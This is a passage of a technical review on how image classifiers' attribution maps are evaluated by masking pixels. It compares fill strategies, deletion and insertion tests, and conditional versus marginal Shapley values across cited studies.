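Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumor" from an intact scan, and again when shown only some of the relevant areas. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas instead, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still clearly visible. Over many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be.

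LIME would give a badly misleading explanation here, rating the background as very important because the diagnosis depends on whether the background is present. The network is a transformer, so this kind of failure isn't confined to convolutional networks. Transformers can run with some patches left out entirely, but this one was given black patches instead.

Masked areas that are irrelevant to a radiologist may still be relevant to the network. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. When tested, the networks did better for all five conditions on X-rays with the lungs masked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

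Part of this could be an artefact, because keeping only the lungs removes more of the picture and cuts along their edges. But other networks that Sourget and colleagues trained and tested on X-rays without lungs also did well. They scored at least 0.74 with a whole rectangle around the lungs missing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area outside the lungs clearly contains usable information, and a classifier trained on whole X-rays may well have learned to use it. Results differed for networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. They scored 0.78 when trained and tested on the optic disc alone, which is the part doctors examine, and 0.58 when trained and tested without it.

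The brain-scan network might likewise have relied on some feature of the surrounding tissue. If so, it predicted "healthy" partly because masking removed information, even if that label looks odd to a doctor. But lost information may not fully explain the prediction, because Sridhar and colleagues improved accuracy on masked scans with a simple correction that used only the network's outputs. Such a correction can't restore evidence that masking removed, so the outputs must still have contained information about the tumour that the top label didn't reflect.

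### Eight colours, eight explanations

LIME fits its explanations to a classifier's outputs on masked images, so any missingness bias in those outputs also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the fill colour, using black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. If the filler were neutral, the eight explanations of a prediction would be nearly the same.

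For each of the 28 pairs of filler colours, the k highest-scoring patches were compared using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of 20 patches that have 10 in common contain 30 different patches, so their similarity is 0.33. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 196 patches share about two, for a similarity of roughly 0.05. Averaged over 10,000 photographs, the explanations for ResNet-50 agreed little more than random ones did. Changing the filler from white to black would therefore have changed which patches seemed most important to the network.

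Next, they tried to grade the explanations with a short deletion test, removing the k highest-scoring patches and recording how many images kept their original label. They ran the test on ResNet-50 with four explanations of each prediction:

- LIME's explanation for that same network
- LIME's explanation for another ResNet-50, trained from a different random starting point
- LIME's explanation for a vision transformer
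- a random ranking of the patches

All four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate. So did a different kind of explanation, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score as much as possible.

This result could mean that either the explanations or the test was worthless. The experiment on the ordinary ResNet-50 can't show which, because filler was used both to make the explanations and to grade them. Jain and colleagues blame the bias during grading, which outweighed the importance of the patches. When they repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on images with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanations did best. This shows that LIME and the deletion test can both work on a convolutional network, but not which of them failed in the first experiment.

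The finding is a poor basis for dismissing attribution maps in general. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) cites a more recent comparison on photographs of objects, in which several attribution methods beat a random baseline after correction for the number of tests. The paper's own result, for software that detects AI-generated images, was negative. It attributes the difference to the task, because the signs of a generated image are spread through its texture rather than concentrated in an object. It also argues that a random map is too weak a control, and that a method should have to beat the best trivial alternative. The table above supports this, since a random ranking is easy to beat with super-pixels but lowers accuracy faster than a sensible ranking with black squares.

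Sridhar and colleagues also warn that explanations can be misleading by design because a model behaves differently on ordinary and masked images.

### Confident with 95% of the pixels masked

Classifiers can also stay confident in correct answers when masking leaves hardly any of the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they searched for the 5% of pixels (about 51 of 1,024) that best preserved a network's confidence in its original prediction.

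Carter and colleagues' search starts from the whole image. At each step it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn with the average colour, then permanently masks the one whose masking reduces confidence the least. The pixels that remain unmasked longest form the subset. For ImageNet this would take billions of classifier runs per image, so they used gradients to choose 100 pixels to mask at a time, and kept 10% of the image.

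The table compares the accuracy of ordinary networks, which had not been trained on masked images, on these subsets and on random subsets of the same size.

| Network and data | Intact images | Selected pixels only | Random pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
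| Inception v3, ImageNet (10% kept) | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (10% kept) | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks were on average between 0.01 and 0.04 more confident when given only the selected pixels than when given the whole photographs. Four people who looked at 100 such images got 19.2% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose to 68.2% when they saw half the pixels. In ImageNet photographs, the selected pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

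Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person, as happened here. They argue that the patterns are real regularities in the data. Their main evidence is that new networks trained and tested only on the selected 5% were almost as accurate as networks trained on whole photographs.

But the original network chose those pixels using the whole photograph, to support the class it had predicted, so the choice itself may reveal the prediction. A search that favours blue pixels whenever the network predicts "ship" will produce subsets that a new network can easily classify, even if 51 pixels picked without using the prediction would reveal very little.

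The accuracies fit this suspicion fairly well. ResNet20 reached 92.5% when trained on whole photographs, but 94.9% when trained and tested on pixels selected by ResNet18. ResNet18 reached 95.2% on whole photographs, but only 92.5% on pixels selected by ResNet20. In both cases, accuracy on the selected pixels was close to the selecting network's accuracy on whole photographs. Networks trained on random subsets give a better idea of how much information 5% of the pixels contain. They reached between 50% and 54%, which is well above chance but far too low to justify 99% confidence on most photographs.

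The selected pixels are also specific to the network that chose them. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of images showing only the pixels it chose, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random starting point, correctly labelled only 25.8% of them. If the pixels held strong evidence that any network trained on whole photographs would recognise, the second network should have done much better.

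### What confidence means on a masked image

The selected and random subsets contain the same amount of filler, yet the networks classify the selected ones correctly more than nine times out of ten, while their accuracy on the random ones is at chance. Confidence on images outside the training distribution may therefore be far too low, which is the usual worry about deletion tests, or far too high, and the share of pixels removed doesn't determine which.

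The two cases differ in the search. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to keep 51 pixels out of 1,024, and training constrained the network's output on none of the resulting images. A search for high confidence among so many unconstrained outputs is likely to find it. The kept pixels are unmodified, which is why Carter and colleagues contrast their subsets with adversarial examples, but the other 95% of pixels are new, and so is every edge between a kept pixel and the filler.

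The artefact, meaning the part of the drop in probability that lost information doesn't explain, can be negative here. Suppose an ideal reader that didn't know how the pixels had been chosen would give the right class a probability of 0.50, and the network gives it 0.99. The filler and the search have then together added 0.49. A tester who looked only at the total drop would see almost none, and might conclude that the other 95% of the photograph was irrelevant.

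Carter and colleagues conclude instead that a faithful explanation of such a network ought to highlight meaningless pixels, just as a correct map highlights the cross on the X-rays. But their experiment doesn't establish that the network uses those pixels when it classifies the whole photograph. A subset of pixels can be enough to produce a prediction even if other pixels produced the original one, and there may be many such subsets.

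Overconfidence could also explain these predictions, since many networks are overconfident even on ordinary photographs. Carter and colleagues therefore calibrated their classifiers by dividing all the logits by a constant fitted on intact images. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.80. With calibration, the average subset needed for 99% confidence grew only from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20, and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 photographs reached 99% confidence, compared with 9,048 before.

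However, calibration on intact images doesn't carry over to masked ones. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured calibration at different levels of masking, using a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. When masked pixels were filled with zeros, the error for ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 0.42 nats at the worst masking level. For comparison, a two-class classifier that assigned 90% confidence to answers that were right 55% of the time would have an error of about 0.41. The worst errors were 0.26 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for SigLIP, a newer model that matches images with text. Fitting the usual constant on intact images raised the vision transformer's worst error to 0.31.

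The errors mostly grew as more of the image was masked, but for ResNet-50 they were largest at low levels of masking. A deletion curve combines confidences from all these levels, so the same confidence can correspond to different accuracies near the curve's left and right ends.

Decker and colleagues prove a result that helps to separate the parts of this problem. It implies that the average logarithmic loss on masked images, a standard penalty for giving the right class a low probability, is the sum of two terms:

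average loss = uncertainty about the class given the network's output + calibration error

Only the second term measures whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. The first includes the information lost with the missing pixels, but also evidence in the remaining pixels that the network failed to use because of the filler. For example, a network could give each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001 whenever an image contains a black patch. It would be perfectly calibrated on masked images, but its deletion curve would still collapse at the first step.

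## Filling the gaps with a fixed colour, noise or blur

A neutral fill value would remove what the pixels showed without adding an artefact. Flat colours are not neutral, since Jain and colleagues got almost entirely different LIME explanations of the same ResNet-50 predictions when they changed the fill colour. Noise or blur might do better, because flat, sharp-edged patches are rare in photographs.

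Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, put all three options into a common form. Each pixel has a mask value m, which runs from 1 (kept) to 0 (removed):

- Constant: new pixel = m × original + (1 − m) × average colour
- Noise: new pixel = m × original + (1 − m) × random value
- Blur: new pixel = weighted average of the pixels around it, over an area that widens as m falls

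### Black, and the average colour

Filling a region with black removes nothing if the region is already black. Black is the obvious filler because a black pixel has the value zero, but a deletion test that uses it would leave a black cat's fur intact while counting it as deleted. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn against zeros for images with a black background for the same reason.

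The problem is easiest to see in the formula for integrated gradients, an attribution method that compares the image x with a baseline image x′ in which everything is supposed to be missing:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

Here f is the output and ∂f/∂xᵢ is its gradient with respect to pixel i. If the pixel already has the baseline's value, the first factor is zero, so the attribution is zero however large the gradient is. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts aren't highlighted in the map when the baseline is black.

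A made-up classifier for two-pixel images shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Its score for "magpie" is f = 0.5 × (1 − x₁) + 0.5 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. If the first pixel is black and the second is white, f = 1 and both pixels contribute equally.

| Baseline | f(x′) | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
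|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In each row the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), as they always do with this method. The classifier's score is the same for all three baselines, so it can't be used to tell that grey is the best choice here. If the picture contained a grey pixel, the grey baseline would have the same problem.

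*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that a black baseline is common for diabetic eye disease but rejects it for skin cancer, because black is strongly associated with melanoma and the lesion would receive an attribution close to zero. In a deletion test, filling healthy skin with black might add evidence of melanoma.

The average colour of the data set has a better justification, because no other single colour has a smaller mean squared distance from the training pixels. That makes it a reasonable guess at an unseen pixel. For ImageNet it is a brownish grey, so it barely changes the pixels of an elephant, just as black barely changes those of a black cat. A patch of it also has hard edges and no texture. Hooker and colleagues used this filler in the experiment where ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed.

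### Random noise

Noise doesn't single out one colour. A random value can still be close to the pixel it replaces, but Sturmfels and colleagues point out that averaging the attributions over many random baselines largely removes this problem.

Noise adds false texture. Neighbouring pixels in random noise are independent of one another, so a noisy patch contains far more fine detail than most natural surfaces. Photographs that are already grainy are the hard case. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, ran integrated gradients with a noise baseline on photographs with added noise, and adjacent pixels of the same object received very different scores. They also found that a blurred baseline worked badly on blurred photographs, and that after changes in brightness or saturation a black baseline missed dark features such as a boat's hull.

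### Blur, from explanations to the insertion test

Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because they wanted removal to resemble something that could plausibly happen to a photograph. They were searching for the smallest mask that would make a class score fall sharply, and such a search easily exploits artefacts. In one picture, a search with a constant fill produced sharp shapes in the sky instead of hiding the pole it should have hidden. They thought constant colours and noise made artefacts easier to exploit than blur did, because those fills allow sharp colour contrasts.

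They considered blur alone insufficient, so they also shifted the mask at random by a few pixels during the search, penalised abrupt changes in it and enlarged it from a coarse 28 by 28 grid. As a check, they simplified the resulting masks and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of the three fills. The class score fell quickly with all three, so the masks didn't depend on blur. However, the check can't show how much of each fall was artefact, because none of the fills is known to be neutral.

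A year later, Petsiuk and colleagues started their insertion test from a blurred photograph, to avoid sharp-edged fragments, but used a constant colour for their deletion test. They wanted deletion to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, and blurring a small region barely affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse information that remains.

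That is a questionable aim for a test of attribution maps, because an artefact can fool the classifier too. Using different fills for the insertion and deletion tests also makes them harder to compare, since the fill may be the reason a map does well at insertion and badly at deletion.

Coarse shape survives blurring, as Petsiuk and colleagues said. An orange on a green cloth is still a round orange blob after heavy blur. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) averaged insertion scores over 15 combinations of network and data set. A map of random numbers scored 0.30 when they inserted pixels into a black image and 0.53 when they inserted them into a blurred one. Blur also leaves smooth surfaces such as a clear sky or a plain wall almost unchanged, so a blurred baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.

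Blur has not solved the problem for newer networks either. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, applied random masks that left most of each picture visible. They found examples in which deletion, blur and average-colour filling each changed the prediction, for a ResNet and for a vision transformer. They also tested whether each fill could separate real attribution maps from random ones. Deletion separated them poorly on all four networks tested, and the average colour did so on the three convolutional ones. Blur did so only on AlexNet, the oldest of the four.

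By that standard, blur was the best of the three fills, but SmoothGrad ranked first on the convolutional networks with all of them. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and its high scores are scattered across the picture. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it ranked first because of this scatter rather than its accuracy, which fits Wang and Wang's finding about isolated pixels.

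### What happened when researchers varied the baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues computed integrated gradients with several baselines for Inception v4, a convolutional network, on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour or blurred them, and recorded the logit of the true class. Baselines drawn from uniform noise or from other training photographs did better than most. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also blurred the pixels.

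This suggests that a map can do better simply because its baseline matches the filler used in the test. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether the noise baseline would also do better in a test that used noise, but left that experiment to others.

Another version of the test removed one solid box placed at the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map. The object is usually near the middle of the photograph, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place.

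Sturmfels and colleagues also considered a "maximum distance" baseline, which replaces each colour value with whichever end of its range is farther away, so that no pixel can match its baseline. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph, which still contains a lot of information about it, so it hardly represents missing input. They reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

Others have tried to derive a baseline from a definition of missingness. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argued that the choice of baseline had remained ambiguous for lack of a quantitative measure of missingness, and proposed one based on entropy. Choi and colleagues instead compute a separate baseline for each image and network. They change the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases its error on the image, then look for a small change to the image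 that makes the original network respond like the altered one.

With a suitable baseline, confidence should rise steadily along the path from the baseline to the photograph. For a vision transformer, the rank correlation between position on this path and confidence was 0.89 with the computed baseline, 0.71 with black and 0.27 with a blur-based method. This is weaker support for the computed baseline than it seems, because Choi and colleagues chose that baseline to lower confidence. Adversarial attacks also lower a network's confidence through small changes, which need not remove any evidence from the picture.

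### Forty ways to remove pixels

The most systematic comparison comes from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They combined five fills, four numbers of segments per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50, which gives 40 removal strategies. The fills were:

- the average colour of the data set
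- a colour sampled from the image itself
- the matching region of a random training photograph
- a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- inpainting by a diffusion model, a type of image generator

They introduced the reference-out-of-model-scope score to compare the strategies. The tester removes segments in random order and records, at each step, the probability of the class the network predicted for the intact image. The score is the area under this curve, averaged over random orders. It would be the 0.40 in the random column of the invented deletion test at the start of this report. A high score means the network still gives the original class a high probability after many segments have been removed at random.

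Tracking the probability of the original class is important because the highest probability across all classes can rise again late in the test if the filler itself looks like something, such as a checkerboard.

The choice of fill affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of segments, 0.06 for the network and 0.04 for the shape of the segments. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. Filling gaps with regions from other training photographs scored poorly, even though every pixel came from a real picture, because the content of those regions did not match the rest of the image.

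A ResNet-50 trained with a more recent recipe, which altered the training images much more heavily, often stayed confident in the right class when large parts of the picture were a flat average colour, apparently because it had learned to ignore uninformative patches. A standard ResNet-50 did not stay confident, so the same grey patch can be nearly harmless to one network and very disruptive to another with the same architecture.

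Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of a reliable strategy, but the score doesn't distinguish the effect of lost information from that of artefacts. A blur that changed almost nothing would score close to the maximum but be useless for a deletion test. The score works best for comparing fills that remove about the same amount of information.

### Why the two removal orders disagree

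Blücher and colleagues next used each strategy to rank six gradient-based or related attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 strategies produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant segments were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. For strategies with a low reference-out-of-model-scope score, the random baseline beat established methods in both orders.

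Their explanation is that the random curve limits how much a good map can improve on it. Suppose the area under the random curve is 0.40. Removing the most relevant segments first can lower the area by at most 0.40, because an area can't be negative. Removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most 0.60, because the area can't exceed 1. If a harsher filler reduces the random area to 0.10, the range for telling good maps from bad ones shrinks to 0.10 when the most relevant segments are removed first, but grows to 0.90 when the least relevant are removed first.

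With higher-scoring strategies, the curves of the different methods were further apart when the most relevant segments were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92).

The proposed solution, the symmetric relevance gain, adds up a map's improvement over random in both orders:

(least-relevant-first area − random area) + (random area − most-relevant-first area)

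The random area cancels, leaving the area between the two curves. That area is 0.63 − 0.27 = 0.36 for the map in the invented example and zero for a random map.

With this measure, the 40 strategies gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across strategies. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, the standard deviation was about 0.02, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the separate improvements in the two orders.

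Subtracting one curve from the other can also remove some of the artefact. If a map marks scattered pixels, the filler may lower confidence by a similar amount whether the tester removes the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels first, and equal losses cancel. The cancellation is imperfect because confidence can't fall below zero. Once confidence is close to zero in one order, the filler can't lower it much further, but it may still lower it a lot in the other.

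Getting seven rankings instead of 17 or 23 is a real improvement in consistency, but a consistent measure can still be wrong. The comparison also covered only one data set and one architecture, and every map was averaged within segments, so none of the tests removed single pixels. Duan et al. (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-Based Explanations*, found that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation did no better than simple baselines when tested on a wider range of models and data sets.

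*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) nevertheless applies the measure to language models, where the tester can block the network's access to a word without replacing it.

### Changing the settings to change the winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how easily an evaluator could exploit this sensitivity. They tested three attribution methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: saliency, which uses the gradient; Kernel SHAP, a variant of LIME; and LRP. The table gives the area under the deletion curve on their scale, where lower is better.

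| Method | Filled with uniform noise | Filled with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

When only the fill changes, saliency wins with noise and LRP wins with blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues then tested 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice: three fills, three step sizes, and attribution scores with or without normalisation. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three attribution methods won under at least one combination. On ImageNet, some combinations narrowed saliency's lead, but none overturned it.

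Their remedy is to rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks, so that an evaluator can no longer pick one favourable setting. Across all four data sets, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, on a scale where 0 is best. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the difference between LRP and Kernel SHAP means very little.

Averaging across settings also gives a bad setting as much weight as a good one. On ImageNet, saliency had the best score at the usual settings and in all three manipulated comparisons, but the worst average rank, so it must often have come last at other settings. If some of those settings mainly measure the response to filler, they still worsen its average rank. Researchers also have to choose which settings to include, and testing them all takes a lot of computation.

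Current practice varies. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fills with an average colour and scores only the first 5% and 20% of the deletion curve, which avoids the most heavily altered images. *MambaLIFT* (2026) also uses the average colour for its main test but repeats the test with blur, because the results depend on the fill. Repeating a test with a second fill takes little effort and can at least show when a ranking depends on the first fill.

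### Masks with soft edges

Some methods keep the filler but soften its boundary. Petsiuk and colleagues worried that masking pixels independently could act like an adversarial attack, so their method, RISE, draws a small random grid of zeros and ones and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image. The picture then fades into the filler. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) similarly restricts its search for the most influential region to smooth masks.

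Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, extended the idea to other methods, including LIME. They faded each removed segment towards the average colour at its centre. They then scored each pixel separately, based on how strongly each segment's mask had faded it, instead of giving each segment a single score. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks, this raised the symmetric relevance gain for all five methods they tested. For RISE, the gain rose from 15.9% to 17.6% with square segments, and from 18.0% to 18.8% with segments that followed the contours of the image.

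The experiment doesn't quite support the paper's title, because the masks had soft edges in both conditions. It shows that scoring pixels individually helps once the edges are soft, but without a hard-edged comparison we can't tell whether the soft edges reduced the artefact. Part of the gain may come from the test itself. When all the pixels in a segment have the same score, the test removes them in an arbitrary order, while individual scores let it start at the segment's centre.

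Soft edges also make it less clear which information the tester has removed, because a half-faded pixel is only partly removed.

### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik and colleagues proposed altering pixels slightly instead of deleting them. Their test changes each colour value by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, using an adversarial attack called the fast gradient sign method. For each value, the attack computes whether a small increase or decrease would raise the network's error, and moves the value in that direction. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network's confidence usually drops. The tester then restores the original pixels in the order given by the map, as in the insertion test.

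They tested 14 attribution methods and two deliberately poor maps, one of random numbers and one from an edge detector, on the 15 combinations of network and data set. The table shows how often each test ranked the poor maps at the bottom, and how often confidence moved in the expected direction from one step to the next.

| Test | Random map last | Edge map second to last | Steps in the expected direction |
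|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 65% |
| Insertion into black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 67% |
| Insertion into blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 65% |
| One-step changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 97% |

The rankings from one-step changes also agreed somewhat more across the 15 combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for insertion into blur and 0.24 for deletion. The curves began to fluctuate again with larger steps. The test skips some images because the attack failed on them, but a stronger attack that succeeded on every chest X-ray did not change the ranking.

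These are good results for consistency, but the test favours one family of methods. For such small changes, the increase in error is approximately the sum of the sizes of the gradients:

increase in error ≈ (1/255) × sum over all pixels of |∂error/∂xᵢ|

Restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first should therefore undo the damage fastest, almost by construction. SmoothGrad (0.56) and the plain gradient (0.54) did best. In the insertion test with blur, the plain gradient ranked last of the 14 methods.

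The dog is still plainly visible when the colours change by one step in 255, so an ideal reader would lose practically no confidence. Almost all of the network's drop in confidence is therefore an artefact. The test measures which pixels an attack can use to disturb the network, which is useful to know, but not how much the network depends on them. A network can depend heavily on a dog's face and still have small gradients there, if its confidence is already so high that slight changes to the face make no difference.

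## Filling the gaps with plausible image content

Grey, noise and blur all fill the gap with content that is unlikely given the rest of the photograph. The alternative is to fill the gap with plausible content, repeat this with different plausible content, and average the classifier's confidence over the results.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, and a tester hides the dog's face. An image generator fills in the hidden area four times, producing a dog's head three times and a wolf's head once. The classifier gives the four completed pictures "dog" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.25, which average 0.70. The drop of 0.20 estimates the information lost by hiding the face. If the generator is good enough, all four pictures look like ordinary photographs, so the classifier has no unnatural filler to react to.

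### Two kinds of average

Let S be the set of kept pixels, x_S their values, and X an image drawn at random from the data. Removing the other pixels can mean taking either of two averages (E stands for "average of"):

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional average covers only images that match the kept pixels. The marginal average takes the missing pixels from any image, so a piece of sky or a car door may end up where the dog's face was. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

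Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that if a classifier's probabilities are the true ones, its conditional average is the true probability of the class given the kept pixels, which is the confidence an ideal reader would have. A real classifier's average also reflects the classifier's mistakes on complete images.

### Two pixels that are always equal

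A tiny example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart the two averages can be. An image has two pixels, which are either both black (0) or both white (1), with equal probability. The model reads only the first pixel, so f = x₁. For the white image, (1, 1), the averages are:

| Pixels kept | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
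| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal averages differ only when only the second pixel is kept. A white second pixel implies that the first is white too, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal average instead uses random draws of the first pixel that don't depend on the second.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, turns these numbers into one score per pixel. It adds the pixels one at a time, records how much each one changes the average, and takes the mean over every possible order. The second pixel can come first or last, so its score is:

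conditional: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

marginal: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

The same calculation gives the first pixel a score of 0.25 under the conditional version and 0.5 under the marginal one. In both versions, the two pixels' scores add up to 0.5, which is the difference between the model's output (1) and its average output (0.5).

So the conditional version gives half the credit to a pixel that the model ignores. In a deletion test, it makes the opposite error and shows no drop for the only pixel the model reads. If a tester removes only the first pixel from the intact image, the conditional average stays at 1, because the second pixel reveals what the first one was. The marginal average would fall to 0.5.

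*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) changes the example so that the pixels match only with probability p. The second pixel's conditional score is then (p − 0.5)/2, or 0.20 if the pixels match 90% of the time, while its marginal score is zero for any p. The choice of average therefore matters more when the pixels are more predictable from one another.

### Faithful to the data or to the model

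Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right. A model's inputs cause its output, so the way to find one input's effect is to set it directly and leave the others alone. Setting a pixel to white does not change its neighbours, even though seeing a white pixel tells us something about them. The argument doesn't depend on causal relations in the world, because it concerns only the model's inputs. Janzing and colleagues also criticised attempts to "improve" SHAP, a popular package for computing Shapley values. They consider the marginal average the correct definition of removal, whereas SHAP's creators had defined removal conditionally and used the marginal average as an approximation.

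Frye and colleagues defend the conditional version. The marginal average in the two-pixel example uses the model's outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), images that never occur. This is harmless if we know that f = x₁ everywhere. But training would constrain a neural network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it could end up as x₁, x₂ or x₁ × x₂, which give the same outputs on both images. At (1, 1), all three have conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25. Their marginal scores are 0.5 and 0 for x₁, 0 and 0.5 for x₂, and 0.25 each for the product. The marginal scores differ only because the three models give different outputs for the impossible images. Someone who sides with Janzing and colleagues can reply that these are three different functions, so their explanations should differ.

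Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict from 13 features, including sex, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex was switched. The copy was just as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, yet its marginal score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores were similar to the original's. This is a good reason not to use marginal scores to check for discrimination, but it hardly shows that they are wrong about the network, because the copy had stopped responding to the entry for sex and presumably got similar information from the other entries.

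Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. Each data point consisted of 20 noisy readings of a hidden quantity that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five readings were of the opposite value, and a detector learned to identify these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the highest scores. The marginal version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while the conditional version failed far less often. The marginal version failed because it combined readings from different data points, which created new outliers. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square creates an outlier in much the same way.

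In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They simulated loan applicants who reset their highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. Following the marginal scores reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional scores, which had assigned importance to features that the model barely used. In a second simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined how leukaemia samples responded to a drug. The conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes, because the model used only some of the genes that vary together.

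Both of their models were linear. A linear model responds to impossible combinations of features in the same regular way as to ordinary ones, so the marginal version had no out-of-distribution problem. An image classifier is not guaranteed to behave this way. A deletion test is meant to measure what the model uses, so by Chen and colleagues' reasoning it should use the marginal version, but that would mean showing the classifier impossible images, such as a dog with a car door in place of its face. Blücher and colleagues included a fill of this kind among their 40 removal strategies, and it scored poorly. The methods below therefore mostly approximate the conditional version, even though this makes predictable pixels look unimportant.

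### From sampled patches to whole regions

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied the conditional average to small patches. Their method, prediction difference analysis, works as follows:

1. Select a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a 14 by 14 patch around it.
2. Draw ten new versions of the inner patch that fit the ring of pixels between the two.
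3. Run the classifier on each version and average its probabilities for the class.
4. Compare the average with the probability for the intact image.
5. Repeat this at every position, and score each pixel by its average over all the patches that covered it.

The new versions come from a multivariate normal distribution, a simple statistical model of how pixel values vary together. The comparison uses the logarithm of the odds:

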